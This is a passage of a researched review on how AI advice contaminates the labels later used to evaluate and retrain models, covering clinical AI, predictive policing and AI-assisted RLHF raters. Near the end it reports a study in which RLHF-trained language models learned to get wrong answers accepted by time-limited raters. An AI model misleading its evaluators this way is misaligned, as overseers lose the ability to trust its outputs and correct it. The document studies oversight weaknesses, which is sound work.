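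GPT-4 and Llama also matched each other (0.62) better than either matched the people working alone. Labels made with one language model's help would therefore probably favour other language models too, as with the similar model that matched 84%. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) also suggests that language models tend to succeed and fail on the same texts. It simulates 20 annotators who make random errors, and all 20 almost never match the human label at the same time. The real language models all matched it at the same time much more often.

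The participants were not specialists, and Schroeder and colleagues say that experts might resist suggestions better. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, had already found a similar shift among four experts in international policy. The experts assigned topics from a list of 20 to each paragraph of interview transcripts about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's topics shown, and different experts labelled each transcript under the two conditions.

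| | Experts working alone | Experts with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4 (Cohen's kappa) | 43.9% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4's precision | 44.0% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4's recall | 57.7% | 79.5% |

Like the scale in the study by Schulz and colleagues, Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so these figures are not the share of paragraphs on which expert and model agreed. Precision and recall treat the experts' labels in each column as correct. Their averages give F1 scores of about 0.50 and 0.75, close to the change that Schroeder and colleagues found among online workers. The suggestions also saved time here, with the experts reading 225 words a minute instead of 96.

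All four experts agreed more with GPT-4 when they saw its suggestions, but the size of the increase varied a lot. One expert's agreement was 29% on the transcript they labelled alone and 84% on the one with suggestions, while another's went from 60% to 62%. Choi and colleagues report a very small p-value, but they calculated it by treating each paragraph as a separate observation. With only four experts, it is weak evidence of how others would behave.

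GPT-4 had also influenced the list of topics. In an earlier stage, two of the experts drew up a list with GPT-4's suggestions and two drew one up without them. The first pair produced 12 topics, mostly from GPT-4's list, and the second produced 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, including five that GPT-4 had missed, such as policing and surveillance. If every expert had worked from GPT-4's list, those five omissions could not have counted as errors in the test, because the experts would have had no labels for them.

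### Incorporation bias

Medical researchers have studied this problem in diagnostic tests for decades. They measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard. If the test forms part of that standard, the study has incorporation bias and overstates the test's accuracy. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* illustrates this with a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict that a broken finger will need surgery. The reference standard is whether the patient had surgery, and surgeons look at the X-ray when deciding whether to operate.

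*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect blockages in a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from around the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the same images. Pavlou and colleagues consider this reasonable because no independent standard existed, but the study probably overstated how many blocked shunts the scans detect. A hospital that tests its model on its doctors' advised decisions has much the same problem, but it could often get an independent reading.

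The result of the index test can also change how someone reads the reference standard without directly becoming part of it. Pavlou and colleagues call this diagnostic review bias. For example, a radiologist who knows that an ultrasound showed a clot may search the follow-up scan more carefully for one. Advised labels can contain both biases, since an expert may copy a prediction without looking or may look again because of it. Looking again can improve the label, but an expert who does so only for cases the model flagged will still find fewer of the cases it missed.

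Pavlou and colleagues note that an imperfect reference standard can make a test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether both are wrong about the same patients. In the calculation above, the model's measured accuracy is too low against unaided labels (71%) and too high at 90% adoption (97.1%).

When the reference standard is imperfect, the estimated difference in accuracy between two tests can be more reliable than the estimate for either test alone. In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that the estimated difference was usually not far off. It was strongly biased only when one test's errors closely followed those of the reference standard and the other's did not. This is the situation when an incumbent model and a new one are compared using labels that the incumbent influenced.

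The AI's own output can even be counted when setting the correct answers used to judge it. A 2025 commentary, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticises a study that compared commercial AI software with veterinary radiologists on X-rays of dogs and cats. The study defined the correct answer as the majority view of the radiologists and the AI together. There were fewer than six radiologists per case on average, and the AI's vote could change the answer only when they were almost evenly split, but each such change would have favoured the AI.

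### Better labels or echoed labels

Advised decisions may match the model more often because its advice improves them. Experts often do decide better with help. In *Detection and prioritization of COVID-19 infected patients from CXR images*, the radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.88 with an AI's assessment, though some of the strongest readers did slightly worse. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested three radiologists on X-rays of children with suspected intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another. With AI help, they correctly cleared 93% of the children without the condition, compared with 77.1% alone. Their detection of real cases did not improve, at 47.6% with help and 49.7% without, although the AI by itself found 81.7%. A developer who retrained on these advised labels would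 have fewer false alarms in the data but would still miss about half of the real cases, including many the AI had found.

More accurate labels can still give the incumbent an unfair advantage. In the yes-or-no example, suppose the expert adopts 90% of the model's correct predictions and only 30% of its wrong ones. The advised labels are then 90.7% accurate, compared with 85% for the expert alone. But the label repeats the incumbent's mistake in 8.1% of cases, and is wrong where the incumbent is right in only 1.2%. The incumbent therefore scores 86.9% against these labels, while the new model, which is right 90% of the time, scores 82.6%. The advised decisions would be better for patients, but using them as labels would rank the two models in the wrong order.

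Researchers can test whether advice improved the labels by asking someone who took no part in making them to compare advised and unaided labels without knowing which is which. Where their three sets disagreed, Berzak and colleagues had a student who had not worked on the sentence rank the options this way. The students preferred the unaided label to the one corrected from a parser's output in roughly 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. Correcting a parser's output had made the labels somewhat worse, even though the parsers scored higher on them.

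If a parser's advice had only made the labels more accurate, two equally good parsers should have gained about the same from it. Instead, the parser whose output people had corrected gained 6.3 points on average, while the other gained 2.5. The extra 3.9 points are hard to explain as better labels. The blind judges confirmed this. They preferred the human label 74% to 85% of the time where a person had approved an answer that only one parser gave, but only 52% to 58% of the time where both parsers had given the same answer. Berzak and colleagues suggest that people could safely review the answers on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch. That would save time in building a single dataset, but in a feedback loop any mistake the parsers share would return in every round.

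The 1993 study that introduced this way of building datasets came to the opposite conclusion, finding that correcting a program's output was faster than annotating words from scratch and gave more consistent, higher-quality labels. Berzak and colleagues had a second person correct the labels made from scratch, so that both kinds of label had been drafted and then corrected. Without that step, the comparison favours the corrected output, because a draft that somebody has already checked is compared with one person's first attempt. The greater consistency is also weak evidence of quality, because two people who correct the same draft will agree on any mistake that both overlook.

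The same approach would help with the language-model studies, which have no true answers to check against. Schroeder and colleagues could score GPT-4 on the labels that people made with Llama's suggestions, and Llama on those made with GPT-4's. If each model did much better on its own labels than on the other's, people had mostly copied the suggestions. For a diagnosis, later evidence such as surgery or a biopsy can show whether the label was right, provided that doctors order it regardless of the model's prediction. Researchers can also plant wrong suggestions, as Levy and colleagues did with medical codes. An expert whose labels have improved would reject most of them, while one who copies the model would accept them.

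### What a silent trial can't show

Before launch, hospitals often run a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions on live cases but nobody sees them. Decisions in that period are unaided, so the model doesn't influence the labels. This makes a silent trial a sound test of the model as it is at launch, but Adam and colleagues point out that it can't detect error amplification. Nobody can adopt a wrong prediction without seeing it, so the error can't enter the labels for the next update. The trial also doesn't measure how often experts will accept correct or wrong advice.

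In the yes-or-no example, the model would score 71% against the experts' unaided decisions in the silent trial. After launch, with half of its predictions adopted, the same model would score 85.5% on the hospital's records. The hospital could easily mistake this 14.5-point rise for proof that the model works better in practice than in testing. Retraining might later make the model worse while this score stayed high, much as the AUC in one intensive-care simulation stayed level while the false positive rate rose.

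Suppose the hospital then runs a silent trial of the new model, which is right 90% of the time, while doctors continue to see the incumbent's predictions. Those predictions influence the labels, so the new model scores 76% and the incumbent scores 85.5%. The trial still looks as clean as the first one because nobody sees the new model's output. If experts decided the cases without seeing either model's prediction, the new model would score 78% and the incumbent 71%.

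## When acting on advice changes the outcome or the choice of cases checked

In most of the loops described so far, the model influenced an expert's judgement. A model can also distort its future training data when its advice leads to treatment that changes the outcome, or when it affects which cases people check.

### When a correct alarm looks false

Suppose a model predicts which of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, and 100 of them would develop it without early treatment. As in the earlier screening example, the model flags 80 of these 100 and raises 180 false alarms. The staff treat everyone it flags. The treatment prevents half of the 80 cases, so 40 correct alarms now look false even though nobody made a mistake.

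The table compares this record with the one that results when doctors accept half of the false alarms and record them as disease.

| | No influence on the record | Doctors accept half of the false alarms | Treatment prevents half of the flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive labels among the 260 flagged patients | 80 (31%) | 170 (65%) | 40 (15%) |
| Positive labels among all 1,000 patients | 100 | 190 | 60 |
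| Measured FPR | 20% | 11% | 23% |
| Share of recorded cases that the model caught | 80% | 89% | 67% |

When doctors echo false alarms, the retrained model overestimates the risk of patients like those it flagged, and its test scores rise. When treatment works, the retrained model underestimates that risk, putting it at 15% instead of 31%, and the test scores fall. A developer who mistakes the falling scores for decay may retrain the model on these records, which would weaken the signals that made its alarms useful.

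Both errors can occur in the same hospital. If the doctors also recorded half of the false alarms as sepsis, 130 of the 260 flagged patients would have positive labels, and no one could tell from that total how much each error contributed.

The label of a successfully treated patient is true, unlike an echoed false alarm. The 40 patients did stay well, and 15% is a fair forecast for similar patients as long as the old model keeps raising alarms about them. The forecast becomes misleading when doctors read it as the risk without treatment and treat patients less.

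### What happens when developers keep updating

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, set out the causal argument. It runs as follows:

1. Before any score is in use, developers collect patients' characteristics, *X*, and outcomes, *Y*, where *Y* = 1 is a bad outcome. They fit a score, *ρ*₀, that estimates the probability of *Y* = 1 given *X*.
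2. The hospital puts *ρ*₀ into use. Doctors see it and change what they can, such as a patient's medication. They cannot change other things, such as age.
3. The outcome now depends on *X* in two ways: directly, and through the score and the doctors' response to it.
4. Developers fit a new score, *ρ*₁, to the characteristics from before the treatment and the outcomes from after it. This score estimates the probability of *Y* = 1 given *X* and do(*ρ*₀), where do(*ρ*₀) means that someone computed the old score and showed it to doctors.
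5. The hospital replaces *ρ*₀ with *ρ*₁, which removes the conditions under which *ρ*₁ was accurate.

Liley and colleagues call this naive updating. In one of their examples, a drug raises the risk of an emergency admission. Doctors see the danger from the first score and take patients off the drug, so admissions fall. The second score links the original prescriptions to the improved outcomes, so it underestimates the drug's danger.

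To study repeated updates, they assume that a higher score leads doctors to do more and that doing more lowers the risk. The higher the current score, then, the lower the next one, and exactly one score would stay the same after an update. If doctors respond mildly, successive scores alternate above and below that score, moving closer to it each time. If doctors respond strongly, the scores end up alternating between two values.

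An invented example shows why even the mild case is bad for patients. Suppose a group has a 40% risk without treatment, and doctors' efforts remove a share of that risk equal to the score. The first score is 40%, so the doctors remove 40% of the risk, and 24% of the patients fall ill. The second score, learned from those outcomes, is 24%, so the doctors do less and 30.4% fall ill. The third score is 30.4%, the next two are 27.8% and 28.9%, and the process settles with both the score and the share who fall ill at 28.6%. The score is then perfectly accurate, but more patients fall ill than the 24% under the first score.

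If doctors instead treat only patients with a score above 20%, and treatment cuts the risk from 40% to 10%, the scores alternate between 40% and 10% each time the model is retrained. Doctors then leave the whole group untreated under every second version of the model.

Liley and colleagues assume that the hospital wants to minimize bad outcomes on a limited treatment budget. They show by counterexample that naive updating does not always reach this goal, even when it converges. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can produce worse measured performance, so a hospital might reject an improvement.

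The argument makes the simplifying assumptions that each round starts with new patients, that the effects of earlier treatment have worn off, and that developers discard older data. It shows how updating can go wrong, but not how large the error is in a real hospital. Naive updating does no harm if nobody acts on the score. Liley and colleagues give the example of a heart surgery risk score that doctors can use to inform patients of their prospects without recommending for or against an operation.

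They also consider using the new score alongside the old one. Doctors respond to the first score, then to the second. Because the first stays in use, the second still applies to the conditions in which developers fitted it. Under simplified assumptions, this brings every patient to nearly the same risk level, but with some patterns of response the scores become chaotic. This part of the paper did not go through peer review.

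### The early warning paradox

Averted outcomes also distort comparisons between an old system and its proposed replacement. Hospitals have long used early warning scores, which alert staff when a patient's vital signs suggest deterioration. Researchers often test a new machine-learning model against such a score on past records and find that the model predicts better. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, object that the score was already prompting treatment when hospitals made those records. Patients it helped to save appear in the data as if they had never been in danger.

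A new model that flags the same patients also gets no credit for them, so the comparison favours models that flag different patients, especially patients whom treatment cannot save. When experts' judgements follow the incumbent's advice, the comparison is instead biased towards models that resemble the incumbent.

To illustrate the paradox, Logan Ellis and colleagues used data from King's College Hospital in London to test how well haemoglobin and age each predicted death within 24 hours. Low haemoglobin can be a sign of heavy bleeding, which doctors can treat, but it predicted death no better than chance. Age, which nobody can treat, was a far stronger predictor. Ellis and colleagues ask whether a doctor called about an anaemic patient should therefore see the oldest patient on the ward instead.

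The absurd result illustrates the point well, but the experiment does not prove that treatment caused it. Low haemoglobin is also common in patients who are in no immediate danger, which would weaken it as a predictor of death within a day. Data on blood transfusions would not easily show whether treatment was the cause, because doctors give transfusions to the patients they are most worried about.

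The paradox also requires that alerts lead to effective treatment. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomised trials of pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The alerts changed what doctors did in both trials, but neither showed a benefit for patients. In one, at non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the other group. An alert that changes treatment without helping leaves the outcome labels largely unchanged, and one that does harm adds positive labels. A hospital therefore can't assume that its records understate the risk just because staff respond to the alerts.

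### Forecasts that bring about their own outcome

A wrong forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die, although 40 of them would survive with full treatment. Their doctors believe the model and provide only comfort care, and five survive. The forecast appears right for 95 patients, though only 60 would have died with full treatment. Adam and colleagues had this situation in mind in their intensive-care simulation.

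Like an echoed false alarm, this error leads the retrained model to rate similar patients as even more likely to die. It is harder to discover because the patients did die, so a review of their records will not reveal a mistaken label.

Repeated updates can also settle on more than one stable score. Suppose a group's risk of death is 60% with full treatment and 95% without it, and doctors withhold treatment when the score is above 80%. If the first model puts the risk at 70%, the patients are treated, 60% die, and later models score the group at 60%. If the first model wrongly puts it at 85%, the patients go untreated, 95% die, and later models score the group at 95%. Because both scores are stable, an error in the first model can determine how doctors treat this group for years. Liley and colleagues assume that higher scores lead to lower risk, which excludes such cases, so their model has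 only one stable point.

Outcomes that depend partly on decisions have a similar weakness. Hospitals often train models to predict transfers to intensive care, but a transfer happens only if a doctor orders it. Logan Ellis and colleagues warn that if doctors never send certain groups of patients to intensive care, a model may learn to repeat the pattern. It would give these patients low scores, which would give doctors no reason to change their practice. If a false alarm prompts a precautionary transfer, the alarm goes into the record as correct.

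### Three simulated deployments

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used the records of about 130,000 intensive-care patients from New York and Boston to simulate averted outcomes. When a model changes the recorded outcome, they call the change a label inversion. Their effective intervention rate is the share of the model's correct alarms that lead doctors to prevent the outcome. This rate was 50% in the sepsis example and ranged from 5% to 75% in the simulations.

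They report specificity, the share of truly negative cases that a model classifies as negative (1 minus the FPR). After every update, they reset the threshold so that the model detected 90% of positive cases.

In the first scenario, Vaid and colleagues divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death after admission to intensive care, and repeatedly deployed and retrained it. At an effective intervention rate of only 5%, one retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 without label inversions, 0.48 at a rate of 5%, and 0.41 at 50%. Most of the loss came in the first two or three rounds.

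This loss is surprisingly large for such a low rate, and the averted deaths may not account for all of it. The simulation also included neglect, since staff may pay less attention to patients whom the model rates as safe. It changed the label to the bad outcome for 1% of the patients correctly rated that way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die and the specificity is 0.6. The model correctly clears 540 patients, so neglect adds about five deaths, while a 5% effective intervention rate removes four or five. The added deaths are among patients who look healthy, so a developer who requires the model to catch 90% of all recorded deaths has to lower the threshold a long way to include them. Vaid and colleagues state that retraining damages a model even with little or no neglect, but the figures above include neglect.

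In the second scenario, using one model lowered the specificity of another. The hospital used a model for acute kidney injury while collecting data for a new mortality model. Kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing it also changes the labels for death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. At an effective intervention rate of 5%, 18 of these became survivals, and the mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. At 50%, 185 became survivals, and specificity fell to 0.54. The mortality model's developers would not have retrained anything and might not know that the kidney model existed.

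The third scenario used both models together. When doctors act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes, and the other model's prediction may no longer apply. When doctors followed 10% of the correct alarms, 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions and 141 mortality predictions became invalid. At 75%, the counts rose to 5,841 and 6,962. Effective accuracy, which counts only valid predictions as correct, fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for the kidney model and from 0.49 to 0.35 for the mortality model. The simulation treats every invalidated prediction as incorrect, although a small change in treatment would often leave it accurate.

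ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the ranges from the medical journal version. Specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining in the first scenario and by 8% to 15% in the second, and effective accuracy fell by 1% to 28% in the third. These are relative losses, so a fall from 0.44 to 0.27 counts as 39%.

### CHARTwatch: measurements from a live model

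St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch since October 2020 to monitor patients on its general medical ward and alert staff to those at high risk of unexpected death or transfer to intensive care. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that unanticipated deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital introduced the tool. If the alerts caused the whole drop, a model retrained on data from after that point would have about a quarter fewer of these deaths to learn from.

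Before deciding whether to retrain the model, Colacci, Adam and colleagues, in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, measured how often its alerts averted deterioration. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. The clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to take further clinical action, such as ordering tests or starting treatment, when they agreed with an alert.

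From these observations, Colacci and colleagues chose about 10% as the most realistic effective intervention rate, then simulated retraining at this rate and higher ones. For CHARTwatch, the contamination changed the AUC by less than 2% at any single retraining, but the losses added up over time. Removing patients who had an alert and no bad outcome from the training data may reduce the damage.

These results come from a poster that gives few exact figures, so they deserve less weight than results from a full paper. They still suggest that Vaid and colleagues' simulation exaggerates the damage for some models, since its simulated model lost almost 10% of its AUC after one retraining at half the effective intervention rate. Many of the alerts had little chance of changing anything, because clinicians either expected them or disagreed with them.

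The 10% rate may be too low, however. The simulation assumed that the model catches 70% of the patients who will deteriorate, so if alerts save 10% of those, they avert 7% of all bad outcomes, far less than the 26% fall in deaths. The two percentages measure different outcomes, and the fall may have had other causes. But if the alerts caused all of it and the 70% holds for deaths, the effective intervention rate for deaths would be about 37%, and retraining would do more damage than the poster's estimate for CHARTwatch implies.

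### Success or decay

When a model's accuracy falls, a hospital needs to know whether the model has become worse or has helped to improve care. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of data, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions seemed to be falling. They point out that this could mean better care or a less accurate model, and they list how to handle such biased feedback among the field's unsolved problems.

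A model's performance can also decline for reasons unrelated to averted harm. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems whose developers left them unchanged after deployment. In all four, the predicted risks came to match the actual frequencies less well. The decline was more strongly associated with changes in when and whether data arrived than with changes in the patients. A developer who sees only falling scores could blame outdated training data, whatever the actual cause, and retrain. If the cause was successful treatment, retraining would make the model worse.

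### Cases that nobody checks

A case gets a misleading label when the model's advice sways the human judgement used as the label, or when someone acts on the advice and prevents the predicted outcome. In the selective labels problem, every label may be correct, but the model's predictions determine which cases are labelled.

Suppose the 1,000 patients have a scan for a cancer that only a biopsy can confirm, and doctors biopsy only the 260 whom the model flags. The biopsies find 80 cancers and clear 180 patients. The other 20 cancers are among the 740 patients without a biopsy, so the hospital's data include none of the cancers the model missed. The model therefore appears to have caught 100% of cancers, when it actually caught 80%. Its measured FPR is also 100%, because it had flagged every healthy patient who had a biopsy.

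The developer can't fix this by choosing whether to include the 740 patients who had no biopsy in the training data. If the developer includes them as healthy, 20 patients with cancer have the wrong label, and the next model learns that similar patients are healthy. If the developer leaves them out, 31% of the training cases have cancer, compared with 10% of all patients, and the next model learns nothing about the kinds of patient the old one didn't flag. If the old model never flags a certain rare tumour, biopsies will never find it, however many patients the hospital screens.

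Some missed cancers still enter the record later, when they cause symptoms. Similarly, if content moderators review only the posts that a model flags, they see the harmful posts it missed only if users report them.

### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that the police can send patrols there. Patrols find crimes only where they go, so software trained on those finds will send them back to the same places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this loop with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each neighbourhood. The police draw a ball, patrol the neighbourhood of that colour, and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

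Suppose neighbourhoods A and B have the same crime rate, but past patrols have left ten balls for A and five for B. Two thirds of the patrols go to A, so on average two thirds of the discovered crimes come from there. The data then appear to confirm that A has twice as much crime. Chance can shift the ratio, but the ratio has no tendency to return to equality.

Now suppose each neighbourhood starts with ten balls, and patrols find a crime on 12% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B. A gains balls slightly faster, which brings it more patrols and then more balls. In the long run, almost all patrols go to A, but the drift is slow. Ignoring chance, A gets about 61% of patrols after 2,100 visits and 72% after 31,000. If the police instead always patrolled the neighbourhood with the most balls, B would get no patrols once A took the lead, and crime there would no longer enter the data.

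Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that makes a find count for less where patrols are already frequent. If a share *p* of patrols goes to A, the police add a ball for a crime found there with probability 1 − *p*, and for a crime found in B with probability *p*. The expected gain per patrol is then

- for A: *p* × 12% × (1 − *p*);
- for B: (1 − *p*) × 10% × *p*.

The ratio is 12 to 10 whatever *p* is, so A's share settles at about 55%, which reflects the true difference. Using residents' crime reports also helps, because they don't depend on where patrols go, but Ensign and colleagues found that this only weakens the runaway effect.

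The correction works only if every neighbourhood has some chance of a patrol. In the biopsy example, unflagged patients have no chance of a biopsy, so there are no finds among them to reweight until doctors biopsy some of them, for instance a random sample. The urn model also assumes that patrols don't affect the crime rate. If they deter crime, a heavily patrolled neighbourhood will look safer than it would without patrols, much as the sepsis patients looked less at risk after early treatment.

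## Language models trained on feedback from AI-assisted raters

Companies that build chatbots pay people to judge the chatbots' answers, then train the models on those judgements. Because many answers have become hard to check, developers have experimented with giving raters AI assistance. These raters are then in the same position as the radiologist who sees a prediction before recording a diagnosis.

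### How ratings train a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This gives it broad abilities but doesn't make its answers helpful or true. To improve them, most developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes as the dominant technique for this purpose. In a simple version:

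1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. Human raters score or rank the answers.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' scores.
4. They adjust the language model so that it writes answers the reward model scores highly.

This procedure rewards whatever raters approve of, including mistakes they overlook. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to check each answer, typically three to ten minutes. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often. The raters' false positive rate rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

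An AI helper is meant to catch what the rater would miss. In the earlier notation, *y* is whether the answer is good, *m* is the helper's opinion and *d* is the score the rater records. The main difference from the hospital loop is that one model gives the advice and another learns from the label. Some developers leave the rater out. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgements supplement or replace human ones. When they replace human judgements, the adoption rate is 100% by design.

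### Critiques that help raters find errors

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model at OpenAI to summarise passages and to criticise summaries. Labelers then looked for flaws in summaries written by the model, by people in good faith, and by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. For each kind, some labelers worked alone and others saw eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt with a click. They edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

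Labelers given critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone, and they found the hidden flaw 45% of the time rather than 27%. The people who had hidden the flaws judged 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted labelers. Assisted labelers wrote more critiques, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

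Labelers also gave the model's own summaries lower scores with critiques, averaging 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6 when working alone. A reward model trained on the assisted scores would therefore learn a stricter standard.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested a similar helper for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. The researchers used these bugs and descriptions to train CriticGPT, a model that comments on problems in code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed code without help, even though those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each example.

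Other contractors started their reviews with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Their reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of contractors working alone.

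The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it flagged a problem, they asked a person to review the answer again with its critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

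The difference probably includes many real errors, but the two groups aren't directly comparable because CriticGPT chose which answers went into the first. There was also no independent answer key, so an invented problem counted as a discovery if a contractor accepted it.

Neither paper separately measured how well a helper finds the errors that matter most for training, which are those that a model makes on its own and people usually overlook. People devised the hidden flaws and the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues also tested bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, but an unaided rater had already caught each of those.

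The researchers also didn't train a model on assisted ratings to see whether doing so improved it. McAleese and colleagues assumed that finding more bugs would lead to better training, but warned that a critic could introduce "new consistent biases in labels" that make RLHF less effective.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of an AI helper's output raters should see. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, built a program that searches the web and judges whether a sentence is accurate, then tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The program matched carefully produced human labels on 87.7% of sentences, and individual raters matched them on 75.1%.

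The program was correct on 60.5% of the 280 sentences where it was least confident, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. The researchers therefore sent these sentences to people and used the program's verdict for the rest. They also compared nine forms of help on the uncertain sentences, each with a separate group of raters.

Only one form significantly improved accuracy overall. It showed search results and quotations from web pages but left out the program's reasoning and verdict.

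| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the program was right | When the program was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly below 61.5% |

The full output raised both *r* and *w*. The quotations gave raters something to check without giving them a conclusion, though the 2.5-point gain in the last column could be due to chance. Combining the program's confident verdicts with the majority vote of raters who saw quotations gave 91.3% accuracy.

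The reported accuracies imply that the program mislabelled about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no rater saw, which is around three quarters of all the errors in the combined labels. The program's confidence was the share of up to 50 runs that gave the same verdict, so if it made the same mistake in every run, its confidence would be 100%.

The effect of the help also changed over time. In a later round, raters from the same pool were 82.7% accurate on the full set without help, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing the program's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. A developer who tests a helper only once could later be relying on a result that no longer holds.

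### When the helper shares the model's blind spots

Suppose a chatbot writes code that wrongly assumes a programming function returns its results in alphabetical order, so the code fails on some inputs. A helper built from the same model may make the same mistake and report no problem. If the rater doesn't know the function, the faulty code gets a high score. If another answer sorts the results explicitly, the helper may flag that step as unnecessary, and the rater may mark the correct answer down. Training on these ratings then makes the chatbot more likely to repeat the mistake.

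An invented example shows the effect on the labels. A model writes 200 wrong answers, 120 based on misconceptions and 80 containing slips, such as a mistyped variable. A rater working alone notices half of each kind. One AI helper makes errors unrelated to the model's and finds 70% of each kind. Another shares the model's misconceptions, so it finds 70% of the slips and none of the misconceptions. The rater accepts every valid criticism and checks the remaining answers alone.

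| | Misconceptions approved | Slips approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No helper | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Independent helper | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Helper with the same misconceptions | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Independent helper, rater checks less | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Helper with the same misconceptions, rater checks less | 84 | 17 | 101 |

In the last two rows, the rater checks less carefully when the helper reports no problem and notices only 30% of the errors the helper missed. The clinicians studied by Levy and colleagues similarly marked fewer phrases where the software had made no suggestion. With the related helper, the rater approves about as many wrong answers as without help, and more of those answers rest on misconceptions. In a test with randomly chosen slips, this helper would still find 70% of errors.

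Training on these ratings teaches the model to avoid slips, because raters penalise them, while misconceptions continue to earn high scores. If the developer builds the next helper from the updated model, that helper will probably share the remaining errors. As before, where the process settles depends on how often raters overrule wrong advice and how often they overrule right advice. Similarly, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts that AI agents that learn to do research from systematically flawed human supervision will make systematic errors that later human reviewers are unlikely to catch.

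An independent helper's mistakes don't consistently favour the model's misconceptions, so it can supply corrections that the model lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for this benefit by training stronger models on weaker models' labels. Across 12 pairs, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two models differed more.

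A critic model can help raters even when it has the same knowledge as the model it critiques. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to both summarise and critique, and its critiques helped people find flaws in its own summaries. Their explanation is that recognising an error can be easier than avoiding it. But their tests also suggest that models often have relevant knowledge about a flaw that they leave out of their critiques, so a rater who sees only the critique doesn't benefit from it. McAleese and colleagues started CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same checkpoint, a saved state of one model, and then trained them differently. Their paper doesn't show how many blind spots the two still shared.

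The usual test of a reward model may not reveal corrupted labels. In experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but barely changed the standard accuracy measure. Wu also secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, so asking raters to confirm their earlier choices would be a weak check.

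### How independent another model is

A developer could have its raters use a model from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. They tested 71 models on a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

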